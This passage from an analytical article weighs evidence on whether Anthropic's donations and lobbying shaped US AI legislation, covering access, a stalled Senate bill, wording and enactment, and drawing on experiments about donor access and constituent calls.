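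Experiments give better evidence about cause and effect. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with an advocacy group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. They randomly varied whether each request described the attendees as campaign donors or local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the attendees were described as donors. The study did not measure whether the meetings changed any policy.

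Public First Action's advertisements more closely resemble the experiment in *Call Your Legislator* (2015), in which Bergan and Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would receive phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. This is a large effect for a cheap campaign, but members of Congress receive far more calls than state legislators, and many already have firm views on AI. The Senate bill also never reached a vote, so persuading individual members would not have been enough unless their leaders agreed to hold one.

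### Access, delay, wording and enactment

The evidence is strongest for the kinds of influence that fall furthest short of a new law.

| Kind of influence | Evidence for Anthropic | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Access: officials hear the company's views | Congressional offices received its draft bill, and the White House took its comments on the testing framework | Strong |
| Delay: a bill appears later than it would have | Unnamed sources blamed disagreements with Anthropic for the Senate bill's stall in October | Moderate |
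| Wording: a text changes to suit the company | Massachusetts used phrases from its framework, but no federal text shows a comparable match | Weak for Congress |
| Enactment: a law passes because of the company | Congress passed no such law | None |

#### Access

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had asked the company for a bill text, and the offices that received the draft had already been working on these issues. This is good evidence that they wanted Anthropic's help, but it is not evidence that the $40 million caused their interest, because a leading AI developer with lobbyists and knowledge of its own models would probably have had access anyway. Other companies that gave nothing to Public First Action also commented on the White House's testing framework.

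#### Delay

The October stall comes closest to a direct effect on Congress. If the report is right, Anthropic's objections helped stop a bill that three influential senators were nearly ready to propose. Anthropic would have done this by negotiating rather than advertising, so the relevant spending is its autumn lobbying, not the donations. Its lobbying report for October to December is not due until January. The effect was limited because the committee vote had already been delayed until the lame-duck session for other reasons.

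#### Wording

The FRONTIER Act shares several ideas with Anthropic's framework, including outside evaluation. But Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft on 4 June, six days before Anthropic presented its framework to Congress. Their draft already provided for licensed evaluators, which Anthropic only suggested exploring. Anthropic could have spoken to them privately beforehand, but the published texts do not show that they copied its proposals.

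Mowshowitz worried that later negotiations might start from the terms of Anthropic's draft. Lawmakers might then see a somewhat stronger bill as a generous compromise, even if it was weaker than the one they would have written themselves. The bills introduced in 2027 will give some indication of whether this happened, particularly if they repeat unusual features of the draft, such as the rule against deferring to Commerce's judgement.

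#### Enactment

Congress did not pass a law, so the state AI laws Anthropic had defended remained in force, which was part of what the company wanted. Public First Action also campaigned to protect those laws. But the Senate had rejected the moratorium on such laws before Anthropic's first donation, and Cantwell and other Democrats had their own reasons to resist a weak federal standard. The money may have helped them resist it, but they would probably have done so anyway.
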